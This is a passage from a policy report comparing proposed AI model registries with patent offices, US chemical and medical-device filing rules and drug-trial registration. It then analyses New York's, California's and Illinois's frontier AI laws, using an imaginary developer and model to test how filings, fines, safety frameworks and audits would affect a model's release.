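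Critics blamed the grant on the lack of a substantive examination. IT-Online argues instead that the office seems to have neglected even the formal check it was obliged to make. An article in The Conversation defends the grant as consistent with the country's recent innovation policy, though it concedes that the office may have made a mistake. South African law does not define "inventor", so it is hard to say who is right. Morrison Foerster's *AI as a Patent Inventor* notes that anyone can still challenge the patent in court.

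IT-Online's point is the more useful one for AI registries. The unusual fact was written plainly on the form, and an expert search for earlier food containers would have been irrelevant to it. A clerk can easily check that a box is filled in, but if nobody foresaw the answer, someone with legal authority has to decide whether it is acceptable, even in a system that supposedly checks only paperwork.

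Australia separated the grant of a patent from the power to enforce it. Its innovation patent, for modest improvements, lasted eight years instead of the usual 20. IPWatchdog's *Obvious Inventions Patentable* (2014) says the office usually granted one within weeks, but the owner could not sue anybody until an examiner had certified it. The patent office stated openly that it had not checked whether an uncertified patent was valid, according to Law Wire (2006). The arrangement saved examiners from studying patents that nobody tried to enforce.

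Parliament voted to abolish the scheme after a 2016 report by the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, as the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 42* explains. Patentology records that the abolition became law in February 2020. This does not prove that delayed examination failed, since innovation patents also had a lower standard of inventiveness than ordinary ones. Delayed examination would work badly for AI in any case, because an unexamined model is in use from the day of release, while an unexamined innovation patent could do little until someone wanted to enforce it.

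### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Officials in Washington and London received too many patent applications because even an invalid patent could make money for its owner. Apart from the right to carry on with its business, a developer gets much less from registering a model. An AI registry is therefore more likely to lack necessary entries than to fill up with worthless ones, unless a government attaches some benefit to registration, such as eligibility for public contracts.

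A patent is also not permission to sell. Tate cites research by Petra Moser on the London world's fair of 1851, which found that 89% of British inventions there had no patent. Their makers could still sell them. Even the strict American examiners of 1836 could not keep an invention off the market by refusing a patent, and a refusal left other people free to copy it. Patent history can show how a filing system affects the quality of applicants' claims and how far others trust them, but it cannot show that a filing would keep a dangerous model from release.

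Patent officials seldom considered harm. The American statute required an invention to be "useful", but Ruggles reports that by 1836 it was settled law that this meant only that the invention was not harmful. Justice Joseph Story had read the word that way in *Lowell v. Lewis* (1817). Under the 1793 Act, any question of harm came up in court, after the patent had been granted. Striking down the patent on a poisonous product would have made matters slightly worse, because anybody could then have manufactured it.

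Patents also give opponents a reason to look for faults. A manufacturer who faces a demand for payment will search hard for an earlier machine that would invalidate the patent. But this check was weaker than it sounds. Tate notes that only 257 cases reached the courts between 1770 and 1850, out of 11,962 English patents. It would be weaker still for AI, because the people a dangerous model might injure mostly have no connection to it and no reason to read its file. AI companies sometimes report each other's faults, as one did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. But the English caveat system shows the risk of relying on competitors, who have as much reason to obstruct a good product as a bad one.

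The British experience is the most encouraging for a registry without a power to refuse, but it depended on conditions that AI regulators would have to reproduce. Examiners did not take the applicant's word, and compared each invention with 50 years of earlier specifications themselves. The office then published the result, and an unfavourable one reduced the value of the patent the applicant wanted. There is no comparable body of records for AI safety. Whether officials can tell a new AI model from an old one is a separate problem.

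Suppose a registry published a notice that Heron, Northfield's imaginary model, gives usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A hospital might hesitate to buy it. A company that wanted it to draft invoices would have less reason to care, and someone who wanted the virus would have learned which model to use. A notice restrains a developer only if its customers, insurers or lenders stand to lose by ignoring it. The buyer of a doubtful patent loses money, but most of the loss from a dangerous model may fall on people who never bought it.

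The American officials of 1790 had full power to refuse patents, but Congress abandoned the system because the officials had no time to use that power. Their successors decided that they had no power to refuse, partly because they were not equipped to exercise it. A government that assigns AI safety files to a few busy generalists should expect the same result, whatever powers the law gives them. In Britain, by contrast, the Patent Office recruited specialists by competitive examination before the searches began, and in one round it hired 12 of 71 candidates.

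A seal can also mislead people when the official behind it has done nothing wrong. American clerks applied the 1793 Act as they understood it, and swindlers used the clerks' signatures to collect money. AI registration carries a similar risk if developers can advertise it, as they could with the certificate or logo that McKernon and colleagues propose. A disclaimer like the French one, stating that no official has judged the model safe, would take almost no effort to add.

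Patent history gives mixed support to the hope that registration will lead to something stronger. The United States granted patents automatically for 43 years. Britain began searching for earlier inventions more than 50 years after it created a single patent office, and France had no general examination until 1968. These delays are long by AI standards, though a bad patent is much less urgent than a dangerous model. But the Fry Committee could take its sample only because the Patent Office had kept the specifications. An AI registry could supply similar evidence for reform if it kept developers' test results in enough detail to compare them later with what the models actually did.

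## What have filing rules for chemicals, medical devices and drug trials achieved?

American filing rules for new chemicals and medical devices come closer to a gate on AI models than patent law does, because a company that ignores them cannot legally sell its product. Nobody at the drug trial register judges the research, but a scientist who fails to register a trial may be unable to publish it. The chemicals rule comes closest to an experiment, because in 2016 Congress changed the law so that a new chemical is blocked, rather than allowed, if officials don't respond, but left the companies' paperwork much the same.

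### Chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires a company to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit, the notice covers the chemical's identity, production process, expected volume, uses, disposal and likely exposures. The company must also submit any test data it already has, but it need not run any tests.

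Most companies ran no tests on their chemicals. EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data, and EDF, an environmental group, reports that 67% contained no test data at all. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year. Companies that did test had to show EPA the results, so testing could cost them money and make their filings look worse. The AI registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would give developers a similar reason not to test, since it would collect the results of their own tests without requiring any particular test.

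EPA's scientists filled the gaps with computer models, which predicted a chemical's toxicity from the known effects of similar molecules. GAO cites a 2001 study by PPG Industries in which the predictions were highly accurate for rainbow trout but wrong for the growth of algae in about 25% of cases. EPA officials believed the models produced more false alarms than missed dangers, but acknowledged nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory purposes.

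If EPA did nothing for 90 days after a company gave notice of a new chemical, the company could start production. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) explains that the agency had to find an unreasonable risk and act on it to prevent this. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that officials dropped about 80% of notices from further review and made risk findings on about 20%.

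The officials could restrict a chemical's production or use, or forbid production until the company had tested it. But if they had too little data to judge a chemical, they first had to show either that it might present an unreasonable risk, or that the company would make a lot of it and expose many people or much of the environment. The first is hard to show for an untested chemical. A company that knew little about its chemical was therefore better off than one that had found a problem.

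After the review, the company could also make far more of the chemical than its notice had predicted, or sell it for other purposes, without telling EPA. The agency could prevent this by issuing a special rule for the chemical, but it did so for only a small percentage of chemicals. AI developers face the same temptation to describe a modest use and then sell the model to anyone.

Outsiders could do little to help. About 95% of notices contained information the company claimed was confidential, and EPA lacked the staff to challenge many of these claims. It generally could not show the protected material to state regulators or foreign governments. Some state officials wanted the toxicity data so they could warn emergency crews about what was inside a factory.

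### The same notice with the opposite default

Under the 2016 amendments, EPA must make a finding on every notice before production can start. If it concludes that a chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. Otherwise, the agency imposes conditions or requires tests first. It can restrict a chemical solely because it has too little information to judge it, whereas under the old law it usually let such chemicals through.

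A company still does not have to test its chemical before filing. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains that the 90-day period begins only after EPA has checked that the notice is complete. This check stops few companies. EPA reports that by July 2025 it had classed 157 notices as invalid or incomplete, compared with 2,299 on which it had finished work. Those 2,299 notices ended as follows.

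| Outcome, June 2016 to July 2025 | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EPA allowed production without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
| EPA allowed production with restrictions | 1,016 | 44% |
| EPA blocked production, in some cases only until the company supplied test results | 23 | 1% |
| The company withdrew the notice | 473 | 21% |

Restrictions have become much more common. Even if every risk finding before 2016 had led to restrictions, they would have affected only about 20% of notices, so the share has at least doubled. Congress changed both the legal standard and the default rule, and their effects are impossible to separate. But together they altered the form in which many chemicals reached the market, which is one of the things a meaningful gate has to do.

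Outright refusals remained very rare. EPA issued ten of its 23 blocking orders in fiscal year 2024, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those ten. The withdrawals are harder to interpret, because some companies probably gave up when they expected a refusal, while others may have tired of waiting or lost a customer.

Officials' decisions under the same statute also varied widely. In fiscal 2019 they let through 267 of 402 notices (66%) without restrictions, compared with 20 of 145 (14%) in fiscal 2023. The chemicals may have been different, but a change that large suggests that the agency's policy changed, and that requiring a decision on every product does not settle how strict the decisions will be.

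EPA estimates that the amendments increased its workload about fivefold, and the agency has never caught up. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022, EPA typically finished reviews within the 90 days less than 10% of the time. The National Law Review, citing GAO's figures on 1,163 completed reviews, reports that the share taking 181 days or more ranged from 53% to 90%. EPA blamed a lack of resources. GAO agreed that the agency had too few staff, but also faulted it for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep them.

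On 1 July 2025, 436 notices were pending. In 145 of these cases, EPA was waiting for the company to provide more information or sign an order, so EPA was not responsible for the whole delay. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counted 453 pending on 28 May 2026, of which 416 had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The council lobbies for chemical companies, but its total is close to EPA's earlier one. Law firms report mixed trends. Bergeson & Campbell count 135 completed cases in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, while Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports a slight reduction in the backlog.

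Before 2016, most of those 416 overdue chemicals would already have been in production. Companies now lose sales when EPA is understaffed, whereas previously the public was exposed to unexamined chemicals. Companies have little leverage when EPA misses a deadline, because they still cannot start production without a finding. TSCA allows EPA up to 180 days for a review, but Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* says the agency often gets the applicant's permission to take longer. Presumably many applicants would rather wait than push officials into a hurried, restrictive order.

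GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers for its 2025 report. Sixteen complained of delays, and six said the delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, but the second complaint deserves attention. About 62,000 chemicals were already on sale when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and by 2005 the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of them. A slow review does harm when the new chemical is safer than the one it would replace. An AI gate would have the same weakness whenever a new model was safer than those already on sale.

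EPA received 450 notices in fiscal 2017 but only 192 in fiscal 2024. Delay is a plausible cause of the decline, though these counts can't rule out others. SOCMA (2026), another trade association, published a survey while lobbying for faster reviews, and 70% of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays.

Industry has taken these complaints to Congress. *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026) describes a draft bill that would make it harder for EPA to ask for more time. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reports that a Senate committee followed with a draft on new chemicals in February 2026. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that neither had become law by September, when Congress postponed the changes and extended EPA's power to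 charge companies fees only until 11 December 2026. The reversed default has survived for ten years, but the office that operates it depends on short funding extensions.

Required findings also give outsiders a decision to challenge in court. On 14 August 2026 the legal group Earthjustice announced that two non-governmental organizations were suing EPA for approving two new chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). When officials could let 90 days pass without making a finding, opponents had no finding to challenge. An AI law that required a written finding for each model would let both developers and their critics sue, which would make officials more careful but slower.

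### Medical devices and their predecessors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, are supposed to obtain premarket approval by providing evidence that their devices are safe and effective. Most other devices that need a review go through a cheaper route called 510(k), named after a section of the drug and device statute.

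Under 510(k), a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no new questions of safety and leave it as safe and effective as the predicate. The company must file at least 90 days before it plans to sell the device, and it cannot start selling until the FDA clears it.

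The review article *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports GAO's figures for 2003 to 2007. The FDA considered 13,199 applications for Class I and II devices under 510(k) and cleared 90% of them. It considered 217 original applications for full approval and approved 78%. It also cleared 228 Class III devices under 510(k), although Class III devices were meant to go through full approval. GAO told the FDA to either move such devices to a lower class or require full approval.

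The FDA clears a device by comparing it with an earlier device, called a predicate. It may have cleared the predicate the same way, in a chain that leads back to a device on sale before 1976, when Congress first required review. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced these chains for the synthetic nets that surgeons use to support damaged tissue. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each. Mersilene Mesh, on sale before 1976, had 183.

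The public record contained very little evidence about these eleven ancestor devices. Two were too old to have had a review. The FDA's database had no summary for six others, although the law requires one. The summaries for the last three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details. The database contained no clinical data for any of the eleven. The FDA may hold unpublished evidence, but a surgeon or patient could not check it.

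In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, reviewed 510(k) at the FDA's request. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that a process designed to establish equivalence could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness. The report did not claim that the cleared devices were unsafe. It recommended replacing 510(k), but the FDA kept the process.

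Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA placed in its most serious category, for devices with a reasonable chance of causing serious injury or death. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that they found 80 of the devices, or 71%, had come through 510(k), including 13 Class III devices. Another eight had been exempt from review.

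The 71% is lower than it would be if devices from both routes were equally risky, because on GAO's figures more than 98% of the new devices that passed either kind of review in 2003 to 2007 went through 510(k). *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern among 28,556 devices reviewed between 2008 and 2017. Although 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), a fully approved device had 2.7 times the hazard of recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall compared with a 510(k) device.

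The FDA reserves approval for devices such as heart valves, which can kill a patient when they fail, so more serious recalls are to be expected and do not show that approval is useless. Neither study can show how an approved device would have fared under the lighter check, or the reverse. Zuckerman and colleagues thought full approval might have revealed some of the faults sooner, but they accepted that the trials might have been too small to catch them.

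Comparisons between 510(k) devices are more useful because the devices all took the same regulatory route. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) found that devices cleared by comparison with a predecessor recalled for a serious fault were much more likely to have a serious recall themselves. The law had allowed companies to cite such predecessors. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls were uncommon, but came soon after clearance and mostly involved products with no clinical validation. The study suggests temporary clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data.

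Most cleared devices are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 197 of 3,194 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023, with only 11 recalls in the most serious category. Comparing a device with its predecessor may be adequate for a slightly different surgical instrument, but it is riskier when small changes accumulate over many generations or when nobody examined the first generation. AI developers release new versions far more often than device makers do, so a rule that excused any model resembling its predecessor could soon excuse one very different from the last model anyone tested.

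### Clearance, approval and lawsuits

American courts have treated clearance and approval very differently when patients sue. The device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. Manufacturers argued that a jury that found a design defective in an injured patient's lawsuit would in effect be imposing such a requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected this argument for a device cleared under 510(k). Lora Lohr had needed emergency surgery when her Medtronic pacemaker failed. The Court reasoned that the FDA had compared the pacemaker with earlier ones and had not required any particular design. It noted that a 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for an approval.

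*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had given this device full approval, and the manufacturer could not change the design in ways that affected safety without getting approval again. The Court held that the statute barred Riegel's main claims. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke federal rules, but not on the grounds that the design should have been safer than the one the FDA approved.

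Under the two Medtronic rulings, a company that has passed only a light review can still be sued, while one that has passed a demanding review gets some protection from lawsuits. This is sensible as long as the official review is thorough, but protecting a company after only a light review would be dangerous. AI developers who have to file will have an obvious interest in such protection, and legislators can avoid granting it by accident by stating in the statute that a filing is no defence to a lawsuit. The Medtronic rulings depended on the wording of one statute, so courts would not necessarily draw the same line for AI.

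### Drug trials and the register that judges nothing

Medical researchers can measure many outcomes in one trial, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and days in hospital. If they test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck, the chance that at least one will is about 64%. A researcher who chooses the main outcome after seeing the data can then report a success.

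Registering a drug trial makes it harder to change the trial's main outcome unnoticed. Before the first patient joins, the researcher enters the trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules and main outcome in a public database. Congress passed the law creating the American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 1997, and it opened in 2000. Its staff may query an unclear entry, but ethics committees and drug regulators decide whether the trial is worthwhile and the drug is safe. Readers of the published paper can compare it with the entry to see whether the main outcome has changed.

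Medical journals gave researchers the strongest reason to register trials. An international committee of editors announced that from 2005 its members would not publish trials that were not registered before enrolling patients. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 registered trials in May, before the rule took effect, and 22,714 in October. The editors' deadline was stricter than the one in the later American statute, which allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols.

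Kaplan and Irvin (2015) make the most striking claim for registration in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and food supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

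Tougher comparisons do not explain the fall, because the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%). Companies also helped to fund or supply almost all of the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. The registration theory has more direct support, because 12 of the 25 later trials had significant positive results on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Researchers might therefore have announced a success in almost half of the later trials if they had been free to choose which measure to present as the main one.

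But Kaplan and Irvin rightly do not claim that registration caused the change. All the trials after 2000 had registered and none of the earlier ones had, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in running trials, and journals had adopted stricter reporting standards.

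Their own list of trials shows that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist. Researchers registered these trials before publication, but some could have done so long after the trials began. The 8% is also lower than the rate in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, which examined 120 very large trials in many fields and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably discouraged some selective reporting, but the fall from 57% to 8% does not measure how much.

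The government has been less successful than the journals at enforcement. American law also requires many trials to post their results, usually within a year of completion. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any.

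The journals did little to check reports against registry entries either, although their editors had made registration a condition of publication. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) compared 67 trial reports in five leading journals with the outcomes the researchers had declared in advance. In 58 of them it found discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the editor, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. Goldacre and colleagues could make the comparison only because they had access to the registry entries and protocols.

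### The four tests applied

| | Chemicals before 2016 | Chemicals since 2016 | Devices under 510(k) | Drug trial registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authority refuse the filing? | Yes, if it finds a risk and acts in time | Yes, and it must decide every case | Yes, if the device is not equivalent | Only an unclear or incomplete entry |
| Must the company or researcher wait? | 90 days | Until EPA makes a finding | Until the FDA clears the device | No, but journals require registration before the first patient |
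| Does anyone competent read it? | Specialists, usually without test data | Specialists, with a long backlog | Specialists, who mainly compare it with an older device | Other researchers can, if they choose |
| What does ignoring it cost? | Production is unlawful | Production is unlawful | Sale is unlawful | Rejection by journals, and fines that the government had not used by 2020 |

Under the old chemicals rule, EPA had a waiting period, qualified scientists and the power to object, but most chemicals passed without a finding because the scientists had little information to review and had to act to stop a chemical. The 2016 rule required EPA's specialists to decide every case, which led to more restrictions and a backlog of more than 400 cases. Trial registration made researchers state their aims in public before they knew the results, even though it involved no official verdict.

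### When a register can work without a verdict

Trial registration depends on researchers making a commitment that others can see them break. If an entry states that the main outcome will be deaths within 30 days, a later paper about blood pressure would contradict it. The ownership statement under New York's AI law contains no such commitment. A chemical notice contains forecasts of volume and use, but the company may depart from them freely, and confidentiality prevents most outsiders from noticing.

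Companies could be asked to make the same kind of commitment in an AI register. Before testing Heron, the imaginary model from Northfield, the company would record that it planned 40 attempts to get instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and that it would delay release if more than two succeeded. If 31 succeeded, it could not quietly switch to an easier test or raise the limit. Officials would need to date the entry and publish enough of it for others to compare it with the final report, but they would not need to decide whether two was the right limit. Northfield could publish the number of attempts and the limit while keeping the wording of the dangerous questions secret.

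The company could also release Heron anyway, unless someone it depended on objected. Journals could require trial registration because researchers need to publish for their careers and cannot easily get the same prestige elsewhere. An editor can also check for a registration number in a few seconds. The nearest equivalents to journals for AI are the cloud companies that host models and the large businesses that buy access to them. If they refused models whose developers had not registered a test plan, or had broken the one they registered, a developer would lose sales without any official ruling.

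Those businesses have weaker reasons to be strict than editors. A leading journal receives more papers than it can print and loses little by rejecting one. A cloud company that turns away a frontier model loses revenue to a competitor, and it may also have invested in the developer. A developer can also sell directly through its own website, and it needs no outside host or customer to use the model internally. Legislators could remove the competitive problem by requiring every host and large customer to check the register, much as McKernon and colleagues propose for businesses that use frontier models. But as the journals' record shows, a business that only has to confirm an entry exists may never read it, so someone else must have the access and motive to compare the entry with what the developer did.

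## What must developers file in New York, California and Illinois?

New York, California and Illinois all have laws for developers of frontier models, but none requires an official to approve a model before release. All three set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute and put the heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In New York and Illinois, those companies must file a statement about themselves. They must also publish a report on each new model by the day of release, although Illinois will not require this until 2028. A company that trains a very large model with investors' money but has sold little has lighter duties.

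### New York's statement about the company

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A large frontier developer that trains a model in New York therefore needs the statement before the model is ready for release. Large frontier developers must also pay their share of the supervising office's costs.

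The statement resembles an entry in a company register, with names, addresses, owners and contacts. A private company lists everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so a developer will usually tell the state less about its owners after it goes public.

The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported facts change materially. A new model does not require a new statement. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Section 1428 gives the office no express power to refuse a statement, and no power to remove a company from the list because of what its models can do.

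### Could the office ask for more?

The office can expand the form, because section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and section 1429 lets the office make rules "as needed". It may also consider new reporting duties, such as requiring companies to submit their safety frameworks, which explain how they manage catastrophic risks. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that California's law gives its agency no comparable power. An earlier draft of the California law let the Attorney General make rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the final version instead has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes for the legislature to make.

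New York could turn its register of companies into a register of models without passing another law. If the New York office added a question about how each model performed in tests for dangerous capabilities, a new model would probably count as a material change, and the company would have to update its statement. If the company left the question blank, the office could treat the statement as incomplete and the company's use of the model as unlawful.

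Turning it into an approval scheme would be much harder. Requiring test results does not set a passing score, and a developer could argue in court that the legislature gave the office power to collect information but not to judge models. The office would also struggle to create a waiting period, because the Act lets developers publish their report on a model when they release it. The office could still repeatedly return a form as inadequate, which is the kind of informal control that Guha and colleagues warn about. Because the Act sets no deadline for accepting a statement, officials would have some leverage to do this, but developers would also have a reason to sue.

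### A thousand dollars a day

The fine of $1,000 a day also applies when a company fails to correct a false statement, and the office can impose it only after notice and a hearing. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue would take in enough to pay a full year of fines, $365,000, in about three minutes.

Section 1427 of the full Act, published by the New York State Senate, allows larger penalties. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework.

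The law firm Wiley Rein reads section 1427 as also covering a missing disclosure statement (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Section 1428 favours this reading because its daily fine applies on top of any other penalty in the Act. A developer might argue otherwise, since the Act requires it to "file" the statement, while section 1427 concerns documents it must "publish" or "transmit".

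Suppose the imaginary company with $65 billion in revenue ignored the whole Act for a year in which it released six models. It would owe the state one disclosure statement, one safety framework, six model reports and four quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. If the Attorney General treated these as 12 violations and won the maximum penalty for each, the company would pay $34 million, plus $365,000 in daily fines over the year, for a total of about 0.05% of its revenue.

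A small fine can be enough to make companies register when compliance is cheap. A company's lawyers can prepare the statement in a few hours, so the main cost is the company's share of the office's expenses. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the Act. If five to ten developers split the full amount equally, each would pay about $1 million to $2 million. A company would not save this money by refusing to register, because the office can recover the unpaid share as well as the fine.

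Large developers therefore have little reason not to file the present form. They would have much more reason not to file if the office started asking for information that could stop a launch. Northfield, which has a record of 31 successful attempts to get virus-growing instructions from Heron, might rather pay a few million dollars than disclose it.

A company would probably worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine. The list of registered companies is public, so a large customer or investor might ask why a well-known developer was breaking a simple law. But this pressure only encourages companies to register, because the list contains nothing about their models.

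Section 1427 provides for financial penalties but does not mention court orders to stop a release. The Act preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General could look for that power there.

### The portal and its staff

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take action against companies that do not register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

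The supervising office is DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. His background suits an office that collects documents, but DIGIT will need other people to judge tests of a model's biological weapons risk. When Hochul announced the start of registration, the state had not said how large the office would become. The Attorney General's office announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review.

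The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Hochul launched on the same day as the portal, is supposed to provide scientific help. It has $55 million in donations and capital. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that it will bring together 80 experts and use the computers of Empire AI, a university consortium with about $500 million in public and private funding. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). They will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

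The centre could supply the expertise that critics of registries expect governments to lack. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre a model before release. The researchers can test models already on sale, or any that a developer chooses to share early. When they review a framework, they will assess what a company promises to do and may learn little about the model it is about to release.

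### The report on each model

The transparency report is the document that describes the model. California has required one since SB 53, its frontier AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York will require one from 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states' requirements for these reports, and for safety frameworks, are identical.

Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer posts the report on its website before or at release. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

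Northfield would have to summarise its test results for Heron. It could redact details that endanger the public, provided it explained why and kept the full text for five years. It could then publish the report and release Heron the same morning. The law sets no standard that the results must meet.

The safety framework constrains a release more, because a large developer has to follow it. Among other things, it must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before deployment. If Northfield's framework ruled out releasing any model that gave usable virus instructions more than twice in 40 attempts, releasing Heron would be a violation, and the Attorney General could penalise the company for breaching a limit it had set itself.

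But Northfield also decides how strict its framework is. The New York Act requires thresholds without setting any, so a careful lawyer might advise the company to promise as little as possible. Northfield can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, so it could raise its limit, release Heron at once and explain later. The Attorney General might argue that the old version, still on the website, had misled the public. A minimum notice period before a weaker framework takes effect would remove this problem.

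### The rule New York gave up

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Hochul signed that December required developers to test a model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

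No official would have approved models under that version either. Northfield would have decided for itself whether Heron's risk was unreasonable. But if it decided badly, the state could have challenged the release itself, and that possibility might have led a company to delay a doubtful model. Under the final law, the state can act only if it finds a missing document, an unreported incident, a false statement or a broken promise.

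When Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair, since the bill did not specify how much risk was unreasonable and developers had no agreed test to determine it. In March 2026, before any of the bill took effect, she signed amendments that replaced it with rules modelled on California's.

California had already made a similar retreat. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and SB 53 left this out. Spangler reports that Newsom has recently proposed such a "kill switch", and that Hochul says New York could look into one.

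### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives two starting dates for the law's requirements. From January 2027, large developers must file annual statements of their identity, ownership, contacts and fees, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks. The requirements for frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits start in January 2028.

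Illinois is the first state to require an annual outside audit of whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The full report will go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and the public will get a redacted summary.

An auditor with access to Northfield's records could discover that it had set a limit of two successes and ignored a result of 31. But an auditor who checks compliance would have no reason to object if the framework had set the limit at 40. The audit is also annual, so a model released in January could be in use for most of a year before anyone outside the company reported a breach. The audit would affect releases mainly if managers were more careful because they expected it.

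OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the company called the bill one of the country's strongest frontier AI safety laws and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements. This suggests that developers find the audits acceptable, and it may also mean that they don't expect the audits to stop many releases.

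### California's first year

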